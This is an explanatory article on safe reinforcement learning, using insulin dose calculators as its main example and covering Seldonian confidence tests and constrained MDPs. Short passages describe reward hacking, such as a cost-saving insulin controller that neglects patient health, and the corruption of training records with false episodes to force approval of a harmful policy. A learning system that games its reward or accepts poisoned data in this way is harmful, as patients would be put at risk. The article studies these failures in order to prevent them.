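# Safe reinforcement learning for high-risk applications

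## How reinforcement learning works and where harm can arise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. The method became known for playing board games and video games. Engineers and doctors would also like to use it to drive cars, steer robots and set drug doses, where a mistake can injure or kill someone rather than just lose a game. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how such a program can learn, and then operate, without doing unacceptable harm. Researchers disagree about what counts as unacceptable harm and what would prove that a program avoids it.

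### A dose calculator that adjusts itself

The bodies of people with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Many of them use a bolus calculator, a small program that recommends how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too small a dose leaves blood glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which does its damage over the long term. Too large a dose drives it low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, coma and even death. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, worked with a simple calculator of this kind:

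$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the amount by which one unit lowers blood glucose. For a person at 180 mg/dL with a target of 108, a CF of 12 and a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate, the calculated dose is 6 + 6 = 12 units if CR is 10, and about 13 if CR is 8.5. The right values vary from person to person, and a doctor can only make an educated guess at them from age and weight. A self-adjusting calculator would correct that guess using data from past days. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) cites several dose advisers of this kind that researchers have built with reinforcement learning, and a randomised trial of learning-based mealtime dosing in adults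 with type 2 diabetes.

The *state* is the situation at the moment of decision. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the glucose reading, the carbohydrate eaten, the insulin still active in the body and the time of day. The *action* is the insulin dose. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The formula above is a policy once CR and CF have values, and changing either value gives a different policy. The *reward* is the score for a single step. Thomas and colleagues penalise each minute by the squared difference between blood glucose and 108 mg/dL, and weight a deviation below that level twice as heavily as an equal one above it.

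Rewards add up to the *return*, the total for one episode, here a day. Later rewards usually count for less, which gives

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over everything chance might do.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines the states, actions and rewards with transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. In this model, the present state and action must contain everything relevant to what comes next. The state must therefore include insulin that is still active, because a dose from two hours ago continues to lower glucose and a calculator that ignored it would recommend too much. No sensor captures the whole state of a human body, so for a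 patient the model is always an approximation.

### Why learning requires trying

To improve a policy, a program runs it, records what happened, estimates how well other choices would have done, and moves towards the better ones. Q-learning, the algorithm in *Active Query Selection*, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

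$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with the best estimate for the next state $s'$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.05, each step closes one twentieth of the gap.

Reinforcement learning needs varied data. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a patient uses the same CR and CF every day, the record holds no evidence about any other pair. The program therefore has to explore, trying actions whose effects are still unknown. A common method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. A lot of exploration is needed because meals vary and a single day provides little evidence. To map the average return of different settings for one simulated adult, Thomas and colleagues ran 500 simulated days for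 each pair of values.

### Four ways to do harm

Exploration can cause harm. Thomas and colleagues considered a case in which a physician allowed CR values from 8.5 to 11. For their simulated adult, the best values were near 10, while values near 8.5 often caused low blood sugar, so a calculator that sampled the whole approved range would have caused harm just by gathering data. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that random exploration can damage the learning system or harm the people and things around it. The problem is still open. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that limits real-world use.

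A program that learns only from old records harms nobody during training, but it may still learn a bad policy, and someone may release it. A few unusual weeks in the records can make a dangerous setting look good, as can poorly chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are proven, if at all, only to approach a good policy as data grow without limit, which does not guarantee a good policy for a patient with sixty days of records.

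A policy can also perform well in training and fail in use. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in training or testing and those in use. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured its effects in simulated diabetes care. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, each on a single simulated patient per age group and type of diabetes, and then tested the policies on nine others. For seven of the eight, time in range (the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL) was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the new patients. These seven kept a standard index of glucose risk below the training limit of 5 on the training patients but exceeded it on the new ones, a failure that their training results gave no sign of. The eighth kept glucose in range less than 40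 per cent of the time on both training and new patients. Because each policy was trained on only one patient, a developer with more varied data might see a smaller drop.

The last source of harm is a reward that leaves out what matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulated insulin controller whose reward favours low spending on insulin and hospital visits. A policy trained on this reward saves money but neglects the patient's health risk. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classes its own glucose example as one where the reward and the true goal measure the same concept differently. Rewards based on clinical measures can also fail. One candidate reward in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives 1 whenever glucose is above 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise, so a policy that withheld insulin and left a patient at 300 mg/dL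 would earn the maximum reward.

These sources of harm need separate remedies. Training in a simulator avoids exploration on real patients, but it introduces a mismatch between the simulator and those patients. More data make a bad final policy less likely but can't supply a term missing from the reward.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

An obvious response is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and let the program balance the two. In an example with invented numbers, the calculator has three settings, and a doctor allows an average of at most 15 minutes of low glucose a day. The program maximises the hours glucose is in range minus a weight *w* times the minutes it is low.

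| Setting | Hours in range | Minutes low | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Middle | 16 | 10 | 16 − 10*w* |
| Aggressive | 20 | 20 | 20 − 20*w* |

The doctor wants the middle setting, which is the best of the three that stays within the limit. The aggressive setting scores highest when *w* is below 0.3 but breaks the limit, while the cautious setting scores highest when *w* is above 0.3 but gives up two hours of good control. The middle setting beats the cautious one only if *w* is below 0.2 and beats the aggressive one only if *w* is above 0.4, so no weight makes it score highest. Alternating between cautious and aggressive days could satisfy the limit on average, but such a mixture ties for the highest score only at *w* = 0.3, where every mixture scores the same, including using the aggressive setting every day.

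Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for the continuous problem of minimising cos *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* no higher than a limit ε. The answer is *x* = arcsin ε, but every fixed penalty weight moves the minimum to one end of the interval, either to π/2, which breaks the limit, or to 0, which satisfies it but makes cos *x* as large as possible.

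In easier problems, a good weight exists. If the middle setting gave 18 hours in range, any weight between 0.2 and 0.4 would select it. But a doctor who could work out that interval would already know how each setting affects the patient, and would not need a learning program. The weight is usually found by trial and error. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, finding a weight that met a target for the sparsity of a neural network took seven training runs, and with a patient each run could mean another round of experimental doses. A weight's effect is also hard to judge from its size. The reward of Thomas and colleagues gives lows double weight, but by their formula a minute at 54 mg/dL, which Kwon and colleagues give as the mark of severe hypoglycaemia, is penalised no more than a minute at about 184, barely above the target range.

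Even a well-chosen penalty weight can fail when there is little data. Suppose the aggressive setting's average of 20 minutes of low glucose a day comes from one day in ten with 200 minutes low, and the program tries that setting on five days. The chance that none of the five is a bad day is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The program then estimates zero harm, so the penalty is zero whatever the weight. In simulation, Thomas and colleagues found that a learner whose reward penalised low glucose still often returned policies that made low glucose more common.

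Ramirez and colleagues propose replacing the penalty weight with an explicit limit, which anyone can check and nobody can relax unnoticed. They acknowledge that penalties are suitable for preferences, and that a system that meets the limit on training data can still violate it on new data.

### What a definition of safety has to settle

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where the system must perform reasonably well, keep within safety constraints, or both. These requirements can apply while the system learns, once it is in use, or both. The definition covers the patient on whom the calculator learns and the patient who receives the finished product. Many later papers start from this definition, but each "or both" leaves a choice open, and researchers have chosen differently. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement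 Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several rival meanings, including never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe, obeying human desires, and always being able to return to any state already visited. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers and found no general definition of risk.

A usable definition of safety has to specify how to measure harm and what to compare it with. Researchers usually measure harm or danger with a *cost*, a number assigned at each step and kept separate from the reward. For example, the cost could be 1 for every minute a patient's blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL, or for every minute it is below 54. The standard of comparison matters because a policy that cut a patient's time with low blood glucose from 40 minutes a day to 30 would be an improvement but would still exceed a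 fixed limit of 15.

A safety limit can apply on average or every time. Twenty minutes of low blood sugar every day and 200 minutes on one day in ten have the same average, but the long episode is far more dangerous. Gu and colleagues define limits on the expected total cost, the probability that the total passes a threshold, and the cost at each step; the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes much the same division. Learning can remove only part of the danger. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues separate exploration risk, which shrinks as the program gains knowledge, from domain risk, the chance that even a well-chosen action turns out badly.

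A definition of safety must state whether the requirement holds while the program is learning or only once it has finished. Every guarantee also rests on assumptions, such as that the model of the body is accurate or that future patients will resemble past ones. Vignola and colleagues prove that their method is safe with high probability throughout learning, but only under certain regularity conditions. A hospital would have to judge whether its patients meet those conditions.

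These questions have different answers under five views of safety. Thomas and colleagues accept a new policy only if the data show, at a confidence level the user sets, that it does no more harm than the current policy. Researchers who use constrained MDPs require the policy's expected total cost to stay within a budget, and the algorithms Kwon and colleagues tested take this approach. Others forbid any action that would lead to a state from which harm can no longer be avoided. *Guardian* (2025) similarly fixes in advance which actions are permissible in each state. A fourth group judges a policy by its rare, severe losses and by how well it performs if the model of the world is wrong. Safety engineers assess the whole system, including its sensors, pump, alarms and staff, and ask for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe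 for a stated use.

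## Safe as no worse than current practice, with high confidence

Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Emma Brunskill of Stanford University and their colleagues treat safety as a property of the learning algorithm, meaning the whole procedure that turns records into a policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) set out an early version of this requirement. The user chooses a floor on performance, typically the performance of the policy now in use, and a tolerable failure probability δ. An algorithm counts as safe if the probability that it returns a policy below the floor is at most δ. This bound must hold however the algorithm's hyperparameters are tuned, although a poor choice may stop the algorithm from finding an improvement.

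The 2019 paper on the insulin calculator extended the requirement from performance to any harm the user can measure. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet this requirement *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels who worked with probabilities. Asimov's laws of robotics, by contrast, forbid harm outright. The group explains in *AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst web page for general readers, that a program that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

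Much of the appeal of the 2019 scheme is that the user doesn't need to know in advance which policies are dangerous. A doctor can recognise a dangerous low in a day's glucose readings, but can't predict which values of CR and CF would cause one in a particular patient. The doctor only has to score the days, for instance −1 for a day with a dangerous low and 0 for any other, and the algorithm must work out from the records which policies would make such days more common. UMass Amherst describes this as moving the burden from the user of an algorithm to its designer, who is more likely to know the statistics.

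### What the guarantee promises

The requirement is a single line:

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $D$ is all the data given to the algorithm, such as sixty days of glucose readings, meals and doses. The algorithm $a$ is a function that turns data into a policy, so $a(D)$ is the policy it returns. The function $g$ measures harm, and a value above zero means the policy is unacceptable. For the calculator, $g$ is the average amount of low glucose per day under the new policy minus the average under the current one, so it is positive when the new policy makes lows worse.

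The probability in this formula is only over the data $D$, which includes any random numbers the algorithm uses. For any fixed policy, $g$ is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it, so it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that the policy increases low glucose on average. But if the same patient had eaten different meals in those sixty days, the records would differ and the algorithm might return another policy. With δ = 0.05, the constraint means that if a thousand copies of this patient each kept their own records and ran the algorithm on them, at most about fifty would receive a policy that made their lows worse.

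The function $g$ averages over the chance variation from day to day in the patient's life, so a policy can satisfy $g \le 0$ and still produce a dangerous low on a given day. A user who wants to limit how often an event happens can build that limit into $g$. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier that is acceptable only if it misses a malignant tumour at most 0.1 per cent of the time. The 0.1 per cent is a limit on the classifier's miss rate in use, while δ limits the chance of getting a classifier that exceeds that rate.

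In this framework, an algorithm with too little evidence to support a new policy returns "no solution found", which counts as safe because the current policy stays in place. An algorithm that always returned this answer would satisfy the constraint but be useless, so designers also try to make the answer rare. The answer is sensible for insulin dosing, where a doctor's existing settings are available. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit problems in which someone must make a decision without an existing policy to fall back on.

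Counting "no solution found" as safe also affects how a hospital should read δ. Suppose δ is 5 per cent, and the algorithm finds no solution in 90 runs out of 100 and releases ten policies. Five of the ten could be harmful without exceeding δ, because δ applies to all 100 runs. It limits the chance that a run ends in harm, and the chance that a given released policy is harmful may be much higher.

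### From records to a release decision

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* first puts one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and keeps the other four fifths for a single test.

It then uses the training set to find one candidate policy. Any learning algorithm could do this, but Thomas and colleagues wrote a search that uses the training data to predict each policy's result on the coming test. Among the policies predicted to pass, the search picks the one with the highest predicted performance. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one likely to come closest.

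With few records, such a search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping candidates close to the current policy. If the allowed change is 50 per cent, an action that the current policy takes with probability 0.4 must keep a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses the allowed change by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest. Under the strictest form of the test, this approach cut the data needed for an improvement from 900 episodes to 400 in mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. A bad search wastes time and data but doesn't weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the test that follows.

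The test has to estimate how the candidate would perform, although nobody has used it. It does so by reweighting what happened under the behaviour policy, the one that produced the records. Each episode receives an *importance weight*, which measures how much likelier its actions are under the candidate $\pi_e$ than under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

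Multiplying the weight by the episode's return, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the importance-weighted return.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a calculator picks one of two settings, A or B, at random each morning. The current policy picks A on 80 per cent of days and B on 20 per cent. Returns average 0.44 on A days and 0.74 on B days, so the current policy averages 0.50. The candidate would pick A on 40 per cent of days and B on 60 per cent. A days would be half as common as in the records, so they get a weight of 0.5, and B days would be three times as common, so they get a weight of 3. The average weighted return is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.74 = 0.62, which is what the candidate would average in use (0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.74).

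Reweighting widens the spread of returns. A typical A day now counts as 0.22 and a typical B day as 2.22, although no real return lies above 1. The standard deviation of these two values is 0.8, and ordinary daily variation could easily raise it to 0.9. In an episode with many decisions, the ratios multiply and the spread can become far larger. The method also needs records of the actions the candidate would take. If the behaviour policy never took some of them, the average weighted return understates the candidate's performance, so the error is at least on the cautious side.

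A mean of 0.62 from a sample this noisy doesn't prove that the candidate beats 0.50. The test therefore computes a lower confidence bound, a number that the true average exceeds with probability 1 − δ. One common formula comes from Student's t-test:

$$\text{lower bound} = \bar{X} - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the mean weighted return, $s$ the standard deviation, $n$ the number of episodes in the test set and $t$ a constant of about 1.65 when δ is 0.05. With 500 test episodes, the bound is 0.62 − 1.65 × 0.9/√500, or about 0.55. This is above 0.50, so the algorithm releases the policy. With 100 episodes and the same mean and spread, the bound is about 0.47 and the answer is "no solution found". The candidate is equally good in both cases, but the smaller data set can't rule out that it is worse than current practice. The switch comes at about 155 test episodes.

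### Why the algorithm tests only one candidate

Testing one policy is safer than testing thousands on the same records, because each test has its own chance of passing a bad policy. Thomas and colleagues point out that with two candidates, each wrongly passing with probability δ, the chance that at least one passes can reach 2δ. With 27 harmful candidates and independent tests at δ = 0.05, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75 per cent. Picking the best-looking policy among those that pass then favours the ones that were lucky in the data. For the same reason, the candidate must be chosen using separate records, since a policy chosen because it did well on certain days will look good when tested on those days.

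The 2019 diabetes algorithm had only 27 candidates, all fixed in advance, so it instead tested every one on all the data and made each test stricter. It divided the allowed error of 0.05 by 28, giving one share to each candidate and one to the estimate of how much low glucose the current policy causes. This keeps the total chance of error at or below 0.05, however the tests are related. The method works for a doctor's short list of ideas, but not for the countless policies that a neural network can represent.

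Each repeat of the whole procedure also adds to the chance of a harmful result. Thomas and colleagues note that $k$ runs can return a harmful policy with a total probability of up to $k\delta$. A calculator that updated itself every month at δ = 0.05 could have up to a 60 per cent chance of at least one harmful update in a year. Setting δ to about 0.004 for each run would limit the yearly chance to 5 per cent, but in the example above it would raise the number of test episodes needed from about 155 to 400. In 2019 the group left a guarantee that covers an unlimited number of runs to future work, and suggested using confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often they are checked.

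### Three ways to compute the bound

The t-test is only one option, and its guarantee is approximate because it assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. That assumption becomes reasonable with many episodes, but weighted returns often have a long upper tail, with many small values and a few huge ones.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also uses a concentration inequality, a formula that holds for weighted returns of any distribution as long as they are independent and never negative. It replaces each weighted return $X_i$ by $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$, so that no single episode counts for more than a ceiling $c$, and then subtracts two safety margins:

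$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} Y_i \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

Cutting off large values cannot raise the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the test data to choose the ceiling. In the two-setting example, no weighted return can exceed 3, so a ceiling of 3 changes nothing. With 500 episodes, the formula gives a lower bound of about 0.46, compared with 0.55 from the t-test, and the algorithm would keep the current policy. It would need nearly 800 episodes to release the candidate, about five times as many as with the t-test.

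The bootstrap estimates from the data how much the average might vary. It draws 2,000 new samples with replacement from the recorded weighted returns, computes the mean of each, and calculates the bound from the spread of those means after correcting for bias and skew. It does not assume a normal distribution, but it assumes that the sample represents the true distribution well. This can fail when the sample is small, because it may contain none of the rare large values.

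Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, allowing an error rate of 5 per cent. The concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size. The t-test's error rate was low with small samples and approached 5 per cent as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 per cent at every size. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), describes a similar test with a million trials, in which the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above the limit.

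A user therefore has to choose between a strictly valid bound and approximate bounds that need much less data. In 2019 the group introduced the term *quasi-Seldonian* for algorithms that rely on a reasonable but false assumption, such as a bell-curve distribution. It defends these algorithms on the ground that medical researchers routinely use the same approximations. But "95 per cent confidence" looks the same on a report whichever bound produced it. The group warns that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm contains, and asks designers to state them.

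### Tests on advertising and insulin

The group's early application was online advertising, where a bad policy loses clicks and customers. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement for each visitor to a Fortune 20 company's website, using ten numbers that summarised what the company knew about that person. An episode was up to ten visits by one user, and each click earned a reward of 1.

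Thomas started from a policy that drew clicks on 0.432 per cent of visits. The concentration-inequality method used 100,000 recorded episodes to compute a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.447 per cent for a new policy, which was high enough to justify replacing the old one. The new policy's actual rate was about 0.496 per cent, roughly 15 per cent higher than the old policy's. Thomas and colleagues also ran experiments in which the algorithm improved its policy repeatedly. It never wrongly approved an advertising policy, and it wrongly approved a mountain car policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time, when the allowed error rate was 5 per cent.

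These results came from a simulator that Adobe had fitted to the company's data, and no real visitors saw the new policy. A simulator was the only practical way to learn the true click rate, which Thomas measured over two million simulated episodes. But the simulated visitors followed the same rules before and after the policy changed, so the experiment confirms the statistics but doesn't show whether real visitors would behave as consistently.

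For the 2019 diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for testing insulin treatments. On each simulated day, the calculator drew CR and CF at random from ranges a doctor had approved, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each of the 27 candidates was a rectangle within those ranges, a quarter of the original area, from which the calculator would draw future values. The algorithm could adopt a rectangle only if the t-test indicated with confidence (δ = 0.05) that low glucose would not become worse. Because it used the t-test, the algorithm was quasi-Seldonian.

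The comparison program was almost identical but had no safety test. It chose among the same 27 rectangles, penalised low glucose in its reward, and returned the rectangle with the best estimated return. Each program ran 200 times at each of various record lengths, using data from one simulated adult. The comparison program always proposed a change, often a harmful one when data were scarce. The quasi-Seldonian program sometimes found a safe improvement after one month of data and always did after about five. It never returned a policy that increased low glucose. Zero failures in 200 runs at any one record length is good evidence that the true failure rate for this simulated adult was below about 1.5 per cent.

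The safety test began to approve changes regularly at about 75 days, roughly when the comparison program's choices had become safe 95 per cent of the time, so it was not especially slow. This was partly because the programs used a second, deliberately imperfect patient model to remove some of the noise from their estimates. Without that model, the quasi-Seldonian program made a few more errors, though its error rate was still well under 5 per cent. Dosing by the model alone would have caused frequent lows, but the approach can use an inaccurate model to improve its estimates without relying on that model to choose doses.

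Further runs showed that the program enforces only the constraints the user specifies. The policies that reduced low glucose also increased time spent with high glucose, which the constraint did not cover. When the researchers instead prohibited any increase in high glucose, all 27 candidates either increased it or lowered the return, and the program output "no solution found" in all 32 trials. The program also stayed well within the 5 per cent limit for ten different simulated adults, including some for whom the doctor's ranges were a poor choice.

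In this experiment, the new policy only had to be no worse than drawing settings at random from the whole approved range, including the dangerous CR values near 8.5. A single sensible setting chosen by a doctor would have been harder to beat. The guarantee also covers only the change of policy, not the weeks of random settings that produced the data. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that nobody should use the program on patients as it stands. The program's formula ignores insulin still active from earlier doses, and the simulation left out exercise.

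Thomas and other researchers have since applied the method outside dosing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues use it on language models. They keep the cautious search followed by a separate safety test, but use a learned measure of harmful answers in place of low glucose.

### Copying current practice where data are thin

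The release test applies to a whole policy at once. A candidate that is clearly better before breakfast but uncertain before dinner may fail, and the patient then loses the breakfast improvement too. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes, 2019) presents the main alternative, in which the decision is made separately for each state and action.

The algorithm counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the baseline policy does. Otherwise, the algorithm may change the action's probability, using a model estimated from the records to find the best change. Suppose that before a large breakfast the baseline policy gives 10 units of insulin on 70 per cent of days, 12 units on 25 per cent and 14 units on 5 per cent. Records of 200 such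 mornings would contain about 140, 50 and 10 examples of these doses. With a threshold of 20, the 14-unit dose keeps its 5 per cent probability, and the algorithm gives the remaining 95 per cent to whichever of the other two doses does better in the model.

This approach always returns a policy, which in the worst case is the baseline itself, and it avoids high-variance importance weights. Laroche and colleagues prove, for problems with a finite number of states and actions, that with probability 1 − δ the new policy performs at least as well as the baseline minus a margin, which shrinks as the threshold rises. The weakness is that the threshold needed to prove a small margin is far too high for most data sets, so users pick a lower one that works well in experiments. Under Thomas's definition, a safe algorithm cannot depend on a well-chosen setting in this way.

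Thomas and colleagues raise a different objection, that methods of this type protect only against a fall in the main objective. A policy could raise the overall return by preventing many hours of high glucose while causing a few more dangerous lows, and a guarantee on the return would allow it. A hospital with a separate harm to control therefore has a strong reason to prefer the explicit constraint. If the return already captures everything that matters and the data are unevenly spread, copying the baseline is likely to find improvements that a single test of the whole policy would miss.

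### When the future differs from the records

All these guarantees assume *stationarity*, meaning that future episodes follow the same probabilities as past ones. A patient who takes up running, catches an infection or enters puberty will respond differently to the same dose. The confidence bound can't reflect these changes because it is computed only from old records. Adding more old records would tighten the bound without making it any more relevant to the patient's new condition.

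Thomas calls the assumption that future data will resemble past data "often false" and names it as the main drawback of his evaluation methods. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues note that such assumptions are common in machine learning and that the guarantees become approximate when they fail. They say users should model the problem so that the assumption is as close to true as possible, and add that advertisers often retrain their policies daily to keep up with change. In 2019 the group still listed as an open question whether the bounds could be made to hold when future data differ slightly from past data.

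Training and testing a calculator on the same patient's records removes one important source of change, the move from one patient to another. Kwon and colleagues found large losses when policies trained on one simulated patient were used on others. The same patient can still change over time, and frequent retraining in response has drawbacks. Each new run adds to the total error probability, and discarding old records leaves fewer episodes for the test. In the example above, a patient whose last 500 days were all relevant would get the better policy, while one whose body changed 100 days ago would not. If the change is known, the algorithm fails safely by finding no solution. The method itself does not protect against the dangerous case, a change that nobody has noticed.

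### Corrupted records

The guarantee also assumes that the records are accurate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found that some existing methods were extremely sensitive to false episodes inserted by an attacker. A few such episodes could make these methods accept a policy they should reject.

The weakness comes from importance weighting, which counts an episode with a large weight many times over. In the case above, with 100 test episodes, a mean of 0.62 and a bound of 0.47, the algorithm declined to release the candidate. Adding two false episodes with weighted returns of 3, the highest value possible in that example, raises the mean to 0.67 and the bound to about 0.51, and the algorithm releases the candidate. This can also happen without an attacker. If the software records that the old policy chose a dose with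 probability 0.02 when the true figure was 0.2, the weight of that episode becomes ten times too large.

In reply, Ozisik and Thomas designed an algorithm that caps the importance weights, so that a given number of false episodes can shift the estimate only by an amount the user accepts. They tested it on a simple grid problem and on simulated diabetes treatment. Capping also lowers the estimates for good policies, so the algorithm more often finds no solution. The user must state how many episodes might be false, which is hard for a hospital to know when the errors come from its own software.

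## Safe as average harm kept within a budget

Comparing a new policy with current practice does not help when there is no current practice, or when current practice is itself too dangerous. A robot that starts work in a new factory has no predecessor to match. In such cases many researchers set an absolute limit on harm. They attach a cost to every step alongside the reward, and look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. Eitan Altman worked out the theory of this problem, the *constrained Markov decision process* (constrained MDP), in a book published in 1999. In symbols:

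$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, added up over an episode in the same way as the reward, and $d$ is the limit, or budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. An insulin calculator could have one limit for minutes of low glucose and another for minutes of high glucose, so that a policy could not reduce time spent low by allowing unlimited time spent high.

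### The case for a separate limit

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that constraints should be the field's standard way of stating safety requirements. Safety engineers already work this way, identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them. Setting a limit also means the designer doesn't have to search for a penalty weight. Achiam, Held and colleagues had shown in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) how much can depend on that weight. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated very large penalties. With a weight of 5, it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward.

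A limit can come straight from a requirement such as "no more than one crash in fifty trips". Once the system meets the limit, it doesn't need to give up more reward for safety, whereas a penalty keeps trading reward for further cost reductions that bring little benefit. Ray and colleagues also expect separate costs to be easier to reuse, because a cost for hitting a person makes sense whatever the robot is building.

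Ray and colleagues reject methods that define safety by the return alone, including those that guarantee a minimum return, because a single number must then represent both success at the task and harm. This criticism applies to the minimum return in Thomas's 2015 algorithm, but not to the 2019 version, which measures harm separately. Critics of constraints object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward. Ray and colleagues answer that a program can learn costs from human judgements, as some programs already learn rewards. Safe RLHF later applied this approach to language models.

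### Two routes and the price of safety

A delivery vehicle can take a fast route, which earns 10 per trip and has a 0.05 chance of a crash, or a slow route, which earns 6 and has a 0.01 chance. The operator allows an average crash probability of at most 0.02 per trip. Always taking the fast route would exceed this limit, and always taking the slow one would use only half of it. If the vehicle takes the fast route on a share $q$ of trips, it earns $6 + 4q$ per trip on average and crashes with probability $0.01 + 0.04q$. The crash probability reaches 0.02 at $q = 0.25$, so the best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips and earns an average of 7 per trip.

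Larger problems have too many policies for such a direct calculation. The usual method combines the objective and the constraint into one expression, the *Lagrangian*, using a *multiplier* $\lambda$ that is never negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so finding the policy that maximises $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $r - \lambda c$ at each step. The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight that the algorithm finds, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

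For any policy that stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least as large as $J$. For every $\lambda$, the maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore a ceiling on the best return that the limit allows. The algorithm looks for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest ceiling. In the two-route problem, the ceiling is the larger of $10 - 0.03\lambda$ (always fast) and $6 + 0.01\lambda$ (always slow). It is lowest at $\lambda = 100$, where both equal 7, the best return found above. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that this match between the lowest ceiling and the best return, called strong duality, holds only under certain conditions, such as linearity.

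The multiplier is also the amount of reward the operator gives up for each crash avoided, here 100 units. Tightening the limit from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the reward by 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit, from 7 to 6, because the vehicle must then always take the slow route. An operator who thinks a crash does more than 100 units of damage has reason to choose a tighter limit.

When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the exact policy that maximises expected return within the cost budget. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the solution in terms of $x(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and the transition probabilities place linear conditions on which shares are possible. Linear programming is a standard method for maximising a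 weighted sum under such conditions.

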